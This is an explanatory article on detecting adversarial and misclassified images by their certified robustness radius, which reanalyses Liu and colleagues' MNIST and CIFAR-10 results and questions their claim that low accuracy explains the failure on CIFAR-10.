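# Classifier accuracy, the size of adversarial regions, and rejecting inputs by their robustness

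## What are robustness radii, adversarial regions and rejection?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks, and an attacker can often change the label they return by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. One proposed defence measures how much the pixels of each incoming image can change before the label does, and rejects the image if that amount is very small. The defence relies on correctly labelled images tolerating larger changes than mislabelled ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, found that this held on small networks for handwritten digits but failed against one attack on colour photographs. They attributed the failure to the photograph network's low accuracy.

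### A map of labelled regions

A greyscale image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A neural network classifier computes a score for each label at that point and returns the label with the highest score. It does this for every point in the space, most of which look like noise, so it divides the whole space into labelled regions. Two regions meet at a boundary, where the scores of their labels are equal.

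In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues use images of only two pixels, so each image is a point on a plane. Suppose that a valid input x at (0.50, 0.50) is correctly labelled A. The classifier assigns label B where the first pixel exceeds 0.80, but also in a small square much nearer to x, where the first pixel is between 0.58 and 0.66 and the second is between 0.54 and 0.62. A person would still label every image in that square A. The square is an adversarial region, meaning a set of wrongly labelled points close to a valid input. An adversarial example is a point in this region that an attacker reaches by deliberately altering x.

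The distance from x to the pocket depends on how it is measured. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. From x to the pocket's nearest corner, at (0.58, 0.54), the changes are 0.08 and 0.04, so the L-infinity distance is 0.08 and the L2 distance is about 0.089. The difference hardly matters in two dimensions but can be large in 784, where changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8. Distances below are L-infinity unless otherwise stated.

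Accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the classifier labels correctly. The unperturbed images it mislabels are its natural errors. Accuracy depends only on how the classifier labels the test images themselves, so an adversarial region that contains no test images does not lower it.

Research in this field often uses two collections of images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Each pixel has three colour values, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. CIFAR-10 is much harder to classify. A small convolutional network for either collection slides a handful of filters, each a grid of perhaps 3 by 3 weights, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches. Liu and colleagues' MNIST network has a layer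 of 6 such filters and then a layer of 16. After each of these layers, the network keeps only the largest value in every 2-by-2 block. A layer of 128 units then combines the remaining values, and ten outputs give the scores.

### The robustness radius

The robustness radius of a classifier f at an input x is the largest distance within which every point gets the same label as x. Liu and colleagues write it as

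R(f, x) = max { η : f(y) = f(x) for every y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ η }

where ‖y − x‖ is the distance between the two images. In the two-pixel picture the radius at x is 0.08, because the pocket begins there. Had the pocket not existed, it would have been 0.30.

The formula compares f(y) with f(x), not with the true label, so anyone who has the network can compute the radius of any image, including a misclassified one, without knowing what the image shows. A defence that has to judge new images needs this property, but some definitions in the literature lack it. Kielhöfer and colleagues define their "critical epsilon" only for correctly classified images. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measure the distance to the nearest point whose label differs from the true one, which is zero for every natural error. This is a sensible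 way to evaluate a network on a labelled test set, but it can't be used to detect errors among unlabelled images.

### Two kinds of attack

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into those that search for the worst error within a given distance and those that search for the smallest change that produces any error. The type of attack determines where the resulting adversarial example lies, and so how large its own robustness radius can be.

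The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, moves an image by a fixed amount. It uses the cost function J from the network's training, which is high when the correct label gets a low score. One calculation shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the cost. The attack then shifts every pixel by the same amount ε in the harmful direction:

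x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. The small shifts add up across hundreds of pixels, so a change too faint to see can alter the scores substantially. With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues got one network to mislabel 89.4% of the altered MNIST test images. The method does not consider where the boundary is. If both pixels in the two-pixel picture need to rise, ε = 0.10 moves x to (0.60, 0.60), inside the pocket and 0.02 from its nearest edge. A step of 0.05 stops short of the pocket, and a step of 0.15 goes past it.

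A minimal-distance attack keeps shrinking the change for as long as the label stays wrong, so it ends just past the boundary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) does this by minimising ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ), where δ is the change to the image and g is a penalty that falls to zero once the attacker's chosen label scores at least as high as every other label. The attack uses the smallest weight c at which it still succeeds, so that distance counts for as much as possible. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes an attack that needs only the labels the network returns. It starts from a mislabelled image, such as the original under heavy noise, and uses binary search between that image and the original to get almost to the boundary. It then tests random points nearby to estimate which way the boundary faces, moves in that direction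 and searches again, ending each search on the mislabelled side.

In the two-pixel picture, a minimal-distance attack might finish at (0.581, 0.56), where the robustness radius is 0.001, compared with 0.02 for the FGSM example and 0.08 for the valid input. The better an attack is at finding small changes, the more easily a radius test should catch it. An example from a fixed-size attack can land deeper, but the size of the region limits its radius. In a square pocket 0.08 wide, no point has a radius above 0.04. The defence therefore depends on the width of adversarial regions, which is different from their volume or density. A minimal-distance attack also doesn't have to stop at the edge. Carlini and Wagner's penalty includes a setting, κ, that they leave at zero, and raising it makes the attack look for examples that the network mislabels with more confidence.

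### From a yes-or-no proof to a radius

An attack can only give an upper bound on a robustness radius. If it finds a point with a different label at some distance, the radius is no larger than that distance, but if it finds no such point, it may have missed one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that current minimal-distance attacks each return an upper bound on the true minimum, and that different attacks return different bounds for the same image. A lower bound requires a proof. Programs called verifiers take a network, an image and a distance, and try to prove that no point within that distance of the image gets a different label.

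Tjeng and colleagues explain the two types of verifier using the set of all outputs that the network can produce from points within the distance. A complete verifier uses the exact set, so given enough time it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. It can be slow because of the network's ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit whose input could fall on either side of zero splits the problem into two cases, so the number of cases can grow exponentially. An incomplete verifier uses a simpler, larger set that contains the exact one. If every output in the larger set has the same label, the proof is valid. If some outputs have a different label, they may be ones that no real point produces, so the verifier returns "unknown".

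Complete verification is slow. On a network of only about 100 neurons, Liu and colleagues measured an average of 11 seconds for one complete check and less than 1 second for an incomplete one. Verifiers have improved a great deal since, but complete checks can still take too long on larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the winning verifier on six image classifiers trained specifically to make such proofs possible. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, the verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 checks unresolved, in effect returning "unknown" as an incomplete verifier can. On one CIFAR-10 network, 14% of checks were unresolved.

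A verifier of either type tests one distance at a time. A binary search turns its answers into a radius. The search works because the answers have an order: if the label holds everywhere within 0.016, it holds within every smaller distance too. Liu and colleagues start with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 0.256, test the midpoint, and move one limit to it. They stop when the gap falls below 0.001. For an image whose true radius is 0.0213, a complete verifier would give this sequence:

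| Check | Distance tested | Label holds? | Radius lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.128 | no | 0 and 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.064 | no | 0 and 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.032 | no | 0 and 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.016 | yes | 0.016 and 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.024 | no | 0.016 and 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.020 | yes | 0.020 and 0.024 |
| 7 | 0.022 | no | 0.020 and 0.022 |
| 8 | 0.021 | yes | 0.021 and 0.022 |
| 9 | 0.0215 | no | 0.021 and 0.0215 |

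The search returns the lower limit, 0.021. Suppose instead that an incomplete verifier can prove robustness only up to 0.0143 for the same image. The search treats "unknown" as "no", so the fourth check fails and the search ends at 0.014. This is a certified radius, a proven lower bound on the true radius. Here it is about two thirds of the true value, but on larger networks it can be a far smaller fraction.

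A single check can run for an hour, so even a search of nine checks can be slow. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, ran complete searches on twelve MNIST networks and needed on average 12.7 checks and almost three hours of processor time for each image. Where a check ran out of time, they kept the last distance for which they had a proof. If the label held at 0.003 and failed at 0.005, they recorded 0.003. The proof covers only the network as the verifier models it. *No Soundness in the Real World* points out that a deployed network can compute with a different numerical precision, and constructs networks that use this difference to mislead verifiers.

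### Rejecting by threshold

Threshold rejection refuses every input whose robustness radius, or an estimate of it, is below a chosen value. Liu and colleagues note that once an operator has fixed the threshold, each image needs only one check at that distance rather than the full search. The threshold is hard to choose because raising it to catch more errors also rejects more valid inputs.

For example, a classifier might label ten inputs. Six are valid, with robustness radii of 0.031, 0.026, 0.022, 0.018, 0.013 and 0.007. Two are natural errors, with radii of 0.015 and 0.005. The other two are adversarial examples. The one from a fixed-size attack has a radius of 0.009, and the one from a minimal-distance attack has a radius of 0.001. Without rejection, four of the ten labels are wrong.

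| Threshold | Valid inputs rejected | Invalid inputs rejected | Inputs accepted | Wrong labels among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 8 |
| 0.010 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.016 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 4 |

The false alarm rate is the share of valid inputs that the test rejects, and coverage is the share of all inputs that it accepts. At the middle threshold, the false alarm rate is 17% and coverage is 60%. The strictest threshold removes every error, but it rejects a third of the valid inputs and more than half of all inputs.

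Researchers use the AUROC to measure how well the radius separates valid from invalid inputs without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of invalid inputs rejected against the false alarm rate, and it equals the probability that a random valid input has a larger radius than a random invalid one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. For example, six valid and four invalid inputs make 24 pairs. If the valid input has the larger radius in 21 of them, the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875.

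The AUROC and the false alarm rate do not depend on how common errors are, but coverage does. If each invalid input in the example appeared twice, the AUROC would still be 0.875 and the false alarm rate at 0.010 would still be 17%. Coverage, however, would drop from 60% to 50%, and two of the seven accepted labels would be wrong instead of one of six. A less accurate classifier can therefore do worse under rejection even when the radius separates its errors from its correct labels just as well.

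## Where does the claim about inaccurate classifiers come from?

Liu and colleagues proposed rejecting inputs by their robustness radius in a 2020 paper, which also claimed that an inaccurate classifier undermines the method. They believed they were the first to use the radius this way. Until then, researchers had run verifiers before deployment, on a fixed set of labelled images, to measure how robust a network was. A good result proves that the network is robust around those images, but doesn't guarantee anything about the next image it receives. A stronger guarantee would cover every image that a person can recognise and that the network labels correctly. Nobody could verify that, because there are far too many possible images and no program can supply the correct label for each. Liu and colleagues compromised by verifying each image as it comes in.

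Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) later published the work as *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Local Robustness Verification*, dropping "Runtime" from the title and adding Hengbiao Yu to the four original authors. According to the contents list in dblp's *23rd QRS 2023* (2023), it appeared in the companion volume of a software-quality conference in Chiang Mai that October. The results below and the remark about "holes" are from the 2020 version.

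### The expected difference in radius

Liu and colleagues put their main observation as an inequality between two averages. Take a set of images that reach the network in use. Let X_c be the images that it labels correctly and X_w the images that it labels wrongly. Then

(1/|X_c|) · Σ R(f, x) over all x in X_c ≫ (1/|X_w|) · Σ R(f, x) over all x in X_w

where |X_c| and |X_w| are the numbers of images in the two sets. The sign ≫ means "much larger than", and the authors attach no figure to it. Neither set includes images such as random noise, to which a person would give no label at all. X_w includes both natural errors and adversarial examples of every kind. The inequality can therefore hold overall even if one kind of adversarial example has radii as large as those of valid inputs, and this is what happened on CIFAR-10.

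The authors believe the difference arises because adversarial examples often lie where the network's scores change steeply from one image to the next. The steeper the change, the less the image has to change before another label gets the highest score. Other researchers already knew that a small further change often flips the label of an adversarial example, and one earlier detector looked for this by testing some points near the input. A verifier covers every point within the chosen distance, so it can't miss a label change that falls between the points such a detector tests.

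### Networks, inputs and verifier

Liu and colleagues trained 34 networks, 31 on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, and studied three of the 34 closely. The smallest is a fully connected network for MNIST, in which every unit in one layer receives the output of every unit in the layer before. It has three layers of 30 units followed by ten outputs, and labels 95.82% of the test images correctly. The convolutional MNIST network has layers of 6 and 16 filters and labels 98.62% correctly.

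The CIFAR-10 network follows LeNet-5, a design from 1998. It also has layers of 6 and 16 filters, but each filter is 5 by 5 rather than 3 by 3, and layers of 120 and 84 units come before the ten outputs. Its accuracy is only 73.66%. The remaining networks differ in their number of layers, their width and their activation function, the rule each unit applies to its input. Some use ReLU, and others use sigmoid or tanh, which are smooth curves that level off at both ends.

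For each network the authors collected six categories of test image:

- valid inputs
- natural errors
- FGSM examples with a step of 0.1
- FGSM examples with a step of 0.05
- examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack
- examples from HopSkipJump

They generated the adversarial examples with IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of ready-made attacks, and kept only the attacks that succeeded. They left every setting at its default except for the second FGSM step of 0.05. They call an attack strong if its examples lie close to the original images, so they describe 0.05 as the stronger FGSM setting. By that standard, the two minimal-distance attacks are the strongest.

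The verifier was ERAN, an open-source program with a complete and an incomplete mode. In the incomplete mode, ERAN starts with the set of all images within the chosen distance and, at each layer of the network, encloses the possible values in a simple shape. If the shape also includes values that none of those images can produce, ERAN carries them over into the next layer.

The sample sizes were small. The plots for the three main networks cover the first 100 test images in each category and show how many had a radius above each distance. The comparison of all 34 networks averages over only the first 10 images in each category, because HopSkipJump examples take a long time to generate.

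### Exact radii on a small network

Computing exact radii requires complete verification, and only the fully connected network was small enough for that. Even for this network, each check takes 11 seconds and each image needs nine checks, so computing one radius takes more than a minute and a half, and the 600 images in the six categories take over 16 hours.

The exact radii matched the authors' expectations. Valid inputs had much larger radii than every other category, and the gap was widest for the two minimal-distance attacks. FGSM examples had larger radii at a step of 0.1 than at 0.05. Both patterns are consistent with how far each attack tends to push inputs past the decision boundary.

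Liu and colleagues then ran the much faster incomplete mode on the same images. Some certified radii were zero, meaning ERAN could prove nothing for those images at any distance the search tried. The rest were between 44% and 100% of the exact radius, a range wide enough to reverse the order of two images' radii. For example, a valid input with an exact radius of 0.020 could have a certified radius of 0.0088, while a natural error with an exact radius of 0.010 could have a certified radius of 0.010. A threshold between the two certified radii would reject the valid input and accept the error. Such reversals can't have been common, because valid inputs still had significantly larger certified radii than the other categories.

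In the table of means, the first 10 images in each category on this network had a mean certified radius of 0.0227 for valid inputs, 0.0056 for natural errors, 0.0091 for FGSM with the larger step, 0.0066 for FGSM with the smaller step, 0.0020 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.0009 for HopSkipJump. For valid inputs, two more networks of the same design had means of 0.0183 and 0.0194, so retraining the network could change that mean by about a fifth.

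The paper also tests CLEVER, a program that estimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example without proving anything. On the fully connected network, CLEVER's estimates were much further from the exact radii than ERAN's certified radii were. On this network and the convolutional MNIST network, the estimates separated valid inputs from the other categories less clearly.

Certified radii could be compared with exact ones only on this small network. All the reported results for convolutional networks rely on certified radii alone.

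### Rejection on MNIST

On the convolutional MNIST network, several days of computation did not produce exact radii. The certified radii were all 0.04 or less, well below those on the fully connected network, and their distance from the true values was unknown. The certified radii still separated the categories well. With a threshold of 0.010, the test rejected 3% of valid inputs, 75% of natural errors, 95% of FGSM examples with a step of 0.1, and every example from the other attacks.

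To check that the first 100 images were typical, Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement on 100 random images from each category. Each column of numbers in the table is for one threshold. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of the first 100 images that the test rejected, and the second is the same percentage for the random 100.

| Category | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
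|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 4 | 8 / 7 | 13 / 16 | 24 / 28 |
| Natural errors | 14 / 14 | 28 / 29 | 49 / 48 | 66 / 69 | 75 / 80 | 89 / 90 | 97 / 95 | 100 / 100 |
| FGSM, step 0.1 | 17 / 13 | 42 / 38 | 62 / 59 | 88 / 79 | 95 / 97 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| FGSM, step 0.05 | 27 / 24 | 57 / 56 | 87 / 79 | 100 / 95 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
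| Carlini-Wagner | 48 / 47 | 77 / 79 | 89 / 89 | 96 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| HopSkipJump | 91 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

HopSkipJump examples are the easiest to reject. A threshold of 0.004 rejects all of them without rejecting any valid inputs in either sample. At 0.006, the test still rejects no valid inputs, but it rejects 89% of the Carlini-Wagner examples and about half of the natural errors. Natural errors are the hardest to reject completely. The test rejects all of them only at 0.016, where it also rejects about a quarter of the valid inputs.

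The two samples agree closely, but for natural errors the agreement is weak evidence. A network with 98.62% accuracy mislabels only 138 of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, so any two samples of 100 errors share at least 62 images. Valid inputs are plentiful, so a second sample of them is a real check. The rates are still rough, because three rejections in 100 are consistent with a true false alarm rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

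Percentages within each category also make the natural errors look more numerous than they are. If the rates for the first 100 images held across the whole test set, a threshold of 0.010 would reject about 104 of the 138 natural errors, along with 296 valid inputs. Coverage would be 96%, and the share of wrong labels among the accepted images would fall from 1.38% to 0.36%. Raising the threshold to 0.012 would remove about 19 more errors and reject about 490 more valid inputs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the application, and the authors suggest basing the threshold on the highest false alarm rate the operator can tolerate.

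Valid inputs had the largest mean radius of the six categories on all 31 MNIST networks, whose accuracies ranged from 95.26% to 99.11%. The gap between valid inputs and FGSM examples with a step of 0.1 was much narrower on a tanh network with five layers of 100 units, where the means were 0.0035 and 0.0024, than on the main convolutional network.

A threshold that suits one network may be useless on another. Replacing ReLU with tanh in the convolutional network left its accuracy almost unchanged at 98.73%, but reduced the mean certified radius of valid inputs from 0.0175 to 0.0039. With a mean that low, at least seven of the ten valid inputs must have had radii below 0.010, so the threshold that worked well on the ReLU network would have rejected them.

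Depth had a smaller effect in the same direction. In fully connected ReLU networks with 100 units per layer, the mean certified radius for valid inputs was 0.0162 with three layers, 0.0143 with four and 0.0127 with five. The certified radii alone can't show whether the true radii shrank or ERAN's slack built up over the extra layers.

### Rejection on CIFAR-10

On the CIFAR-10 network the test worked against some errors and failed against others. Valid inputs had clearly larger certified radii than natural errors and examples from the two minimal-distance attacks. Their radii were, however, almost indistinguishable from those of FGSM examples. The means for the first 10 images in each category show how the two convolutional networks differ:

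| Category | MNIST network (98.62% accurate) | CIFAR-10 network (73.66% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs | 0.0175 | 0.0017 |
| Natural errors | 0.0064 | 0.0009 |
| FGSM, step 0.1 | 0.0055 | 0.0017 |
| FGSM, step 0.05 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0021 | 0.0003 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.0011 | 0.0002 |

When two categories have nearly the same radii, any threshold rejects nearly the same share of each. Rejecting most FGSM examples on this network would therefore mean rejecting most valid inputs too. The paper plots the share of invalid inputs rejected against the false alarm rate and likewise concludes that on CIFAR-10 its method "is not very helpful on FGSM attacks".

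All the certified radii for CIFAR-10 are tiny. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean certified radius of a valid input is less than half that gap, so for a typical valid input, ERAN's proof covers no other image that such a file could store. The true radii may be larger, but no complete verifier was available to measure them on a network of this size.

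The other two CIFAR-10 networks had the same design but different activation functions. On the sigmoid network, which was 65.30% accurate, valid inputs had a mean radius of 0.0025, and FGSM examples with a step of 0.1 had a mean radius of 0.0029. On the tanh network, which was 70.68% accurate, the means were 0.0008 and 0.0009. Differences this small could be chance, since each category had only 10 images, but valid inputs did not have a larger mean radius than these FGSM examples on any of the three networks.

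Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that their observation is "valid on all trained networks". The inequality holds as they define it, because X_w combines all the mislabelled images. If the five invalid categories carry equal weight, their combined mean radius on the main CIFAR-10 network is 0.0009, about half of the mean for valid inputs. The low radii of the Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump examples lower this mean. The claim is not true of FGSM examples alone, and an attacker can choose to send only those.

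### The "holes" explanation

The paper explains the CIFAR-10 failure in one sentence. The authors "believe" the network is so inaccurate that it "leaves big 'holes' for adversarial examples" among the possible images. They return to the point when they discuss the rejection curves, where they say only that they believe the accuracy is not high enough.

A third remark concerns attackers who know about the rejection test. They could look for adversarial examples with large radii, and this possibility also led the authors to test whether the radii of valid inputs follow a normal distribution. The authors believe that such adversarial examples "can be hardly found on a neural network with ...". If that is right, making a classifier more accurate should also make the test harder to evade.

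Liu and colleagues do not define or measure holes. The natural reading is that a hole is an adversarial region, and that a big hole is wide enough for an FGSM example to land well inside it. The example would then have a radius as large as a valid input's, so the test would accept it.

In the reported results, though, the CIFAR-10 network's adversarial regions are large only relative to the space around its valid inputs. FGSM examples with a step of 0.1 had a mean certified radius of 0.0017 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0055 on MNIST, so ERAN certified a smaller region around the CIFAR-10 examples. The mean for these examples was lower on CIFAR-10 by a factor of about three, but the mean for valid inputs was lower by a factor of ten, which is the main reason the categories overlapped.

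The paper gives no argument that the regions an inaccurate network mislabels are wide, or that a more accurate network would have narrower ones. The link to accuracy may seem plausible because a network that mislabels 26% of ordinary photographs must assign wrong labels to parts of the space where ordinary photographs lie, and an attacker may be able to use the same regions.

They also ran no experiment that could separate the effect of accuracy from other explanations, such as comparing CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of accuracies or training a deliberately poor MNIST network. Their least accurate MNIST network reached 95.26% and their most accurate CIFAR-10 network reached 73.66%, so every low-accuracy network was also a CIFAR-10 network, and the difference in images or in the tightness of the proofs could have produced the same result. They left out the more accurate CIFAR-10 networks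 that existed in 2020 because those networks usually contained types of layer that the verifiers of the time could not handle.

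## Is low accuracy the reason that rejection failed on CIFAR-10?

Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks were less accurate than the convolutional MNIST networks, but they also had almost four times as many input coordinates, larger filters and an extra layer. Any of these differences could have closed the gap between valid inputs and FGSM examples.

An inaccurate MNIST classifier or an accurate CIFAR-10 classifier would have helped to separate the causes. Bosman and colleagues later measured radii on an MNIST classifier that labels only 75.7% of test images correctly, though only for its valid inputs. For CIFAR-10, ERAN may have been less limited than Liu and colleagues thought. ETH Zurich's project page for it, *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks*, lists residual layers, which add a layer's input back to its output, among those it can verify. Bosman and colleagues later used a different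 verifier to study a residual network that is 88.4% accurate on CIFAR-10.

### The ratio on each network

If low accuracy is the reason that FGSM examples are as robust as valid inputs, the gap between their mean certified radii should widen as networks become more accurate. The ratio of the two means measures this gap.

The table gives the ratio for the 14 convolutional networks, using FGSM examples with a step of 0.1. The second column gives the number of filters in each of the two convolutional layers. The last column is the FGSM step divided by the mean radius of valid inputs.

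| Images and activation | Filters | Accuracy | Valid mean | FGSM mean | Ratio | Step ÷ valid mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 3, 8 | 97.45% | 0.0239 | 0.0089 | 2.7 | 4 |
| MNIST, ReLU | 6, 16 | 98.29% | 0.0188 | 0.0049 | 3.8 | 5 |
| MNIST, ReLU | 6, 16 | 98.45% | 0.0174 | 0.0051 | 3.4 | 6 |
| MNIST, ReLU | 6, 16 | 98.62% | 0.0175 | 0.0055 | 3.2 | 6 |
| MNIST, ReLU | 12, 32 | 98.99% | 0.0170 | 0.0051 | 3.3 | 6 |
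| MNIST, sigmoid | 3, 8 | 97.78% | 0.0249 | 0.0102 | 2.4 | 4 |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 6, 16 | 98.45% | 0.0178 | 0.0053 | 3.4 | 6 |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 12, 32 | 98.85% | 0.0172 | 0.0038 | 4.5 | 6 |
| MNIST, tanh | 3, 8 | 98.56% | 0.0103 | 0.0042 | 2.5 | 10 |
| MNIST, tanh | 6, 16 | 98.73% | 0.0039 | 0.0022 | 1.8 | 26 |
| MNIST, tanh | 12, 32 | 99.11% | 0.0037 | 0.0024 | 1.5 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 6, 16 | 73.66% | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 1.0 | 59 |
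| CIFAR-10, sigmoid | 6, 16 | 65.30% | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.9 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, tanh | 6, 16 | 70.68% | 0.0008 | 0.0009 | 0.9 | 125 |

Every MNIST ratio is higher than every CIFAR-10 ratio. Lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 could explain this, but any other difference between the two datasets could explain it equally well.

The comparisons within MNIST are more informative, but they show no consistent trend. The ratio rises with accuracy among the sigmoid networks, from 2.4 to 4.5, but falls among the tanh networks. The most accurate of all 34 networks, at 99.11%, has a ratio of only 1.5. The number of filters also rises with accuracy in both groups, so even the sigmoid trend may come from width. The ratio also varies when accuracy is nearly constant, from 1.5 to 2.7 among MNIST networks between 97.4% and 97.7%, including the fully connected ones.

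Of the three CIFAR-10 networks, the least accurate, at 65.30%, has the largest radii around valid inputs. If low accuracy alone were shrinking those radii, this network should have the smallest.

These comparisons are uncertain because each mean comes from only ten images. The rejection rates for 100 FGSM examples on the main MNIST network imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.0028 between individual examples, so a mean of ten has a standard error of about 0.0009. With sampling error in the FGSM mean alone, that network's true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 4.7. The ratios for all eight ReLU and sigmoid networks on MNIST fall within this range, so the apparent rise with accuracy in the sigmoid group may be noise. The differences between the three CIFAR-10 ratios are too small to interpret. The overlap on the main CIFAR-10 network is better established, since it also appears in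 the plot of 100 images per category.

### How far a fixed step goes past the boundary

A rival explanation starts from the attack rather than the network. An adversarial example always has a smaller robustness radius than the perturbation that produced it. Suppose that x is a valid input and x′ is an adversarial example made from it. Since f(x) ≠ f(x′), there is a point with a different label, namely x, at distance ‖x′ − x‖ from x′. Therefore

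R(f, x′) < ‖x′ − x‖

The same argument applies to any other point whose label differs from that of x′. For a HopSkipJump example, one such point is the correctly labelled end of the last binary search, so the radius must be smaller than the gap between the two ends when the search stopped. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no such fixed gap, but it also tends to finish close to the boundary. Minimal-distance attacks therefore produce small radii almost by construction, whatever the network's accuracy. On all three CIFAR-10 networks, the mean radii for these two attacks were a quarter or less of the mean for valid inputs.

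For an FGSM example with a step of 0.1, the inequality implies only that the radius is below 0.1, which rules out almost nothing. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2018) notes that FGSM does not guarantee the smallest perturbation. How far it overshoots depends on the step size relative to the distance to the boundary. A step of 0.1 is about 6 times the mean certified radius of a valid input on the main MNIST network, and about 59 times on the main CIFAR-10 network.

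After such a long step, the example need not be near the boundary it crossed. Its radius depends on whichever boundaries are near where it lands, and may be similar to that of an ordinary valid input. The ratio would then be close to 1, as it was on all three CIFAR-10 networks.

Overshoot could also explain the puzzling results of the tanh networks on MNIST. Two of them have very small radii around valid inputs, so the same step is 26 or 27 times the valid mean, and their ratios are the lowest among the convolutional networks on MNIST. But a fully connected tanh network with four layers of 100 units has a ratio of 2.7, even though the step is 22 times its valid mean. Part of the link between high relative steps and low ratios is also arithmetic, because the valid mean is the denominator of the relative step (the last column) and the numerator of the ratio. A network with unusually small valid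 radii will therefore tend to have a high relative step and a low ratio whatever the attack does.

Comparing the two FGSM steps on one network avoids that problem, because accuracy and the valid mean stay the same. On 13 of the 14 convolutional networks, examples made with a step of 0.05 had smaller mean radii than those made with a step of 0.1. Halving the step raised the ratio from 3.2 to 5.5 on the main MNIST network, but only from 1.0 to 1.1 on the main CIFAR-10 network, where a step of 0.05 is still 29 times the valid mean. The comparison is imperfect because a smaller step succeeds on fewer images, and the two sets of examples may come from different originals.

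*Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) varied the depth more directly. The researchers ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 100 images from each dataset and raised κ, which makes the attack look for more confident errors. They used CLEVER to estimate the radii of the resulting examples. As κ went from 0 to 8 on CIFAR-10, the average perturbation grew from 0.41 to 0.99 in L2 distance and the estimated radius grew from about 0 to 0.13. On MNIST, the perturbation grew from 1.71 to 2.53 and the radius from about 0 to 0.17. Changing the attack therefore increased the radius without changing the classifier's accuracy.

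The "holes" explanation is still relevant despite overshoot, because an example can land deep inside a wrongly labelled region only if the region is wide enough. If a step goes through a narrow pocket and out of the other side, the network labels the image correctly again and the attack fails. The FGSM examples that Liu and colleagues kept are therefore the ones the network still mislabelled after the full step. But the results don't show how wide the regions around those examples are.

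### Errors in the measured radii

The comparison between MNIST and CIFAR-10 also depends on how much of each true radius ERAN could prove. Its proofs can become looser with each layer, so the verifier may account for some of the tenfold drop in the valid mean. If the true radii on CIFAR-10 were four times the certified ones, a step of 0.1 would be about 15 times the valid mean instead of 59.

Even a newer verifier leaves a lot of uncertainty on CIFAR-10. Bosman and colleagues allowed an hour for each check on a convolutional network with 65.0% accuracy. For 22% of the test images they studied, no check finished successfully. For the rest, the largest distance they could prove safe and the smallest at which they found an error differed by 0.007 on average. Part of this gap comes from their search, which tested distances 0.0039 apart, but the whole gap is about four times the mean valid radius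 that Liu and colleagues reported on their main CIFAR-10 network.

Looseness cancels out of the ratio if it affects both categories equally. If it doesn't, it can hide a real difference. For example, if ERAN proved 50% of the true radius for valid inputs on CIFAR-10 and 100% for FGSM examples, a true ratio of 2 would appear as 1. Both percentages are within the range found on the small fully connected network, but nobody has measured whether the looseness differs between the two categories on the CIFAR-10 network.

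The precision of the binary search is another concern. Liu and colleagues state its starting limit and tolerance only for their first experiment, on the small MNIST network. If they kept the same settings for CIFAR-10, the search could return only multiples of 0.0005. At least five of the ten HopSkipJump examples would then need a radius of zero to produce the reported mean of 0.0002. On the tanh network, the difference between 0.0008 for valid inputs and 0.0009 for FGSM examples would amount to about two search steps in total across the ten images.

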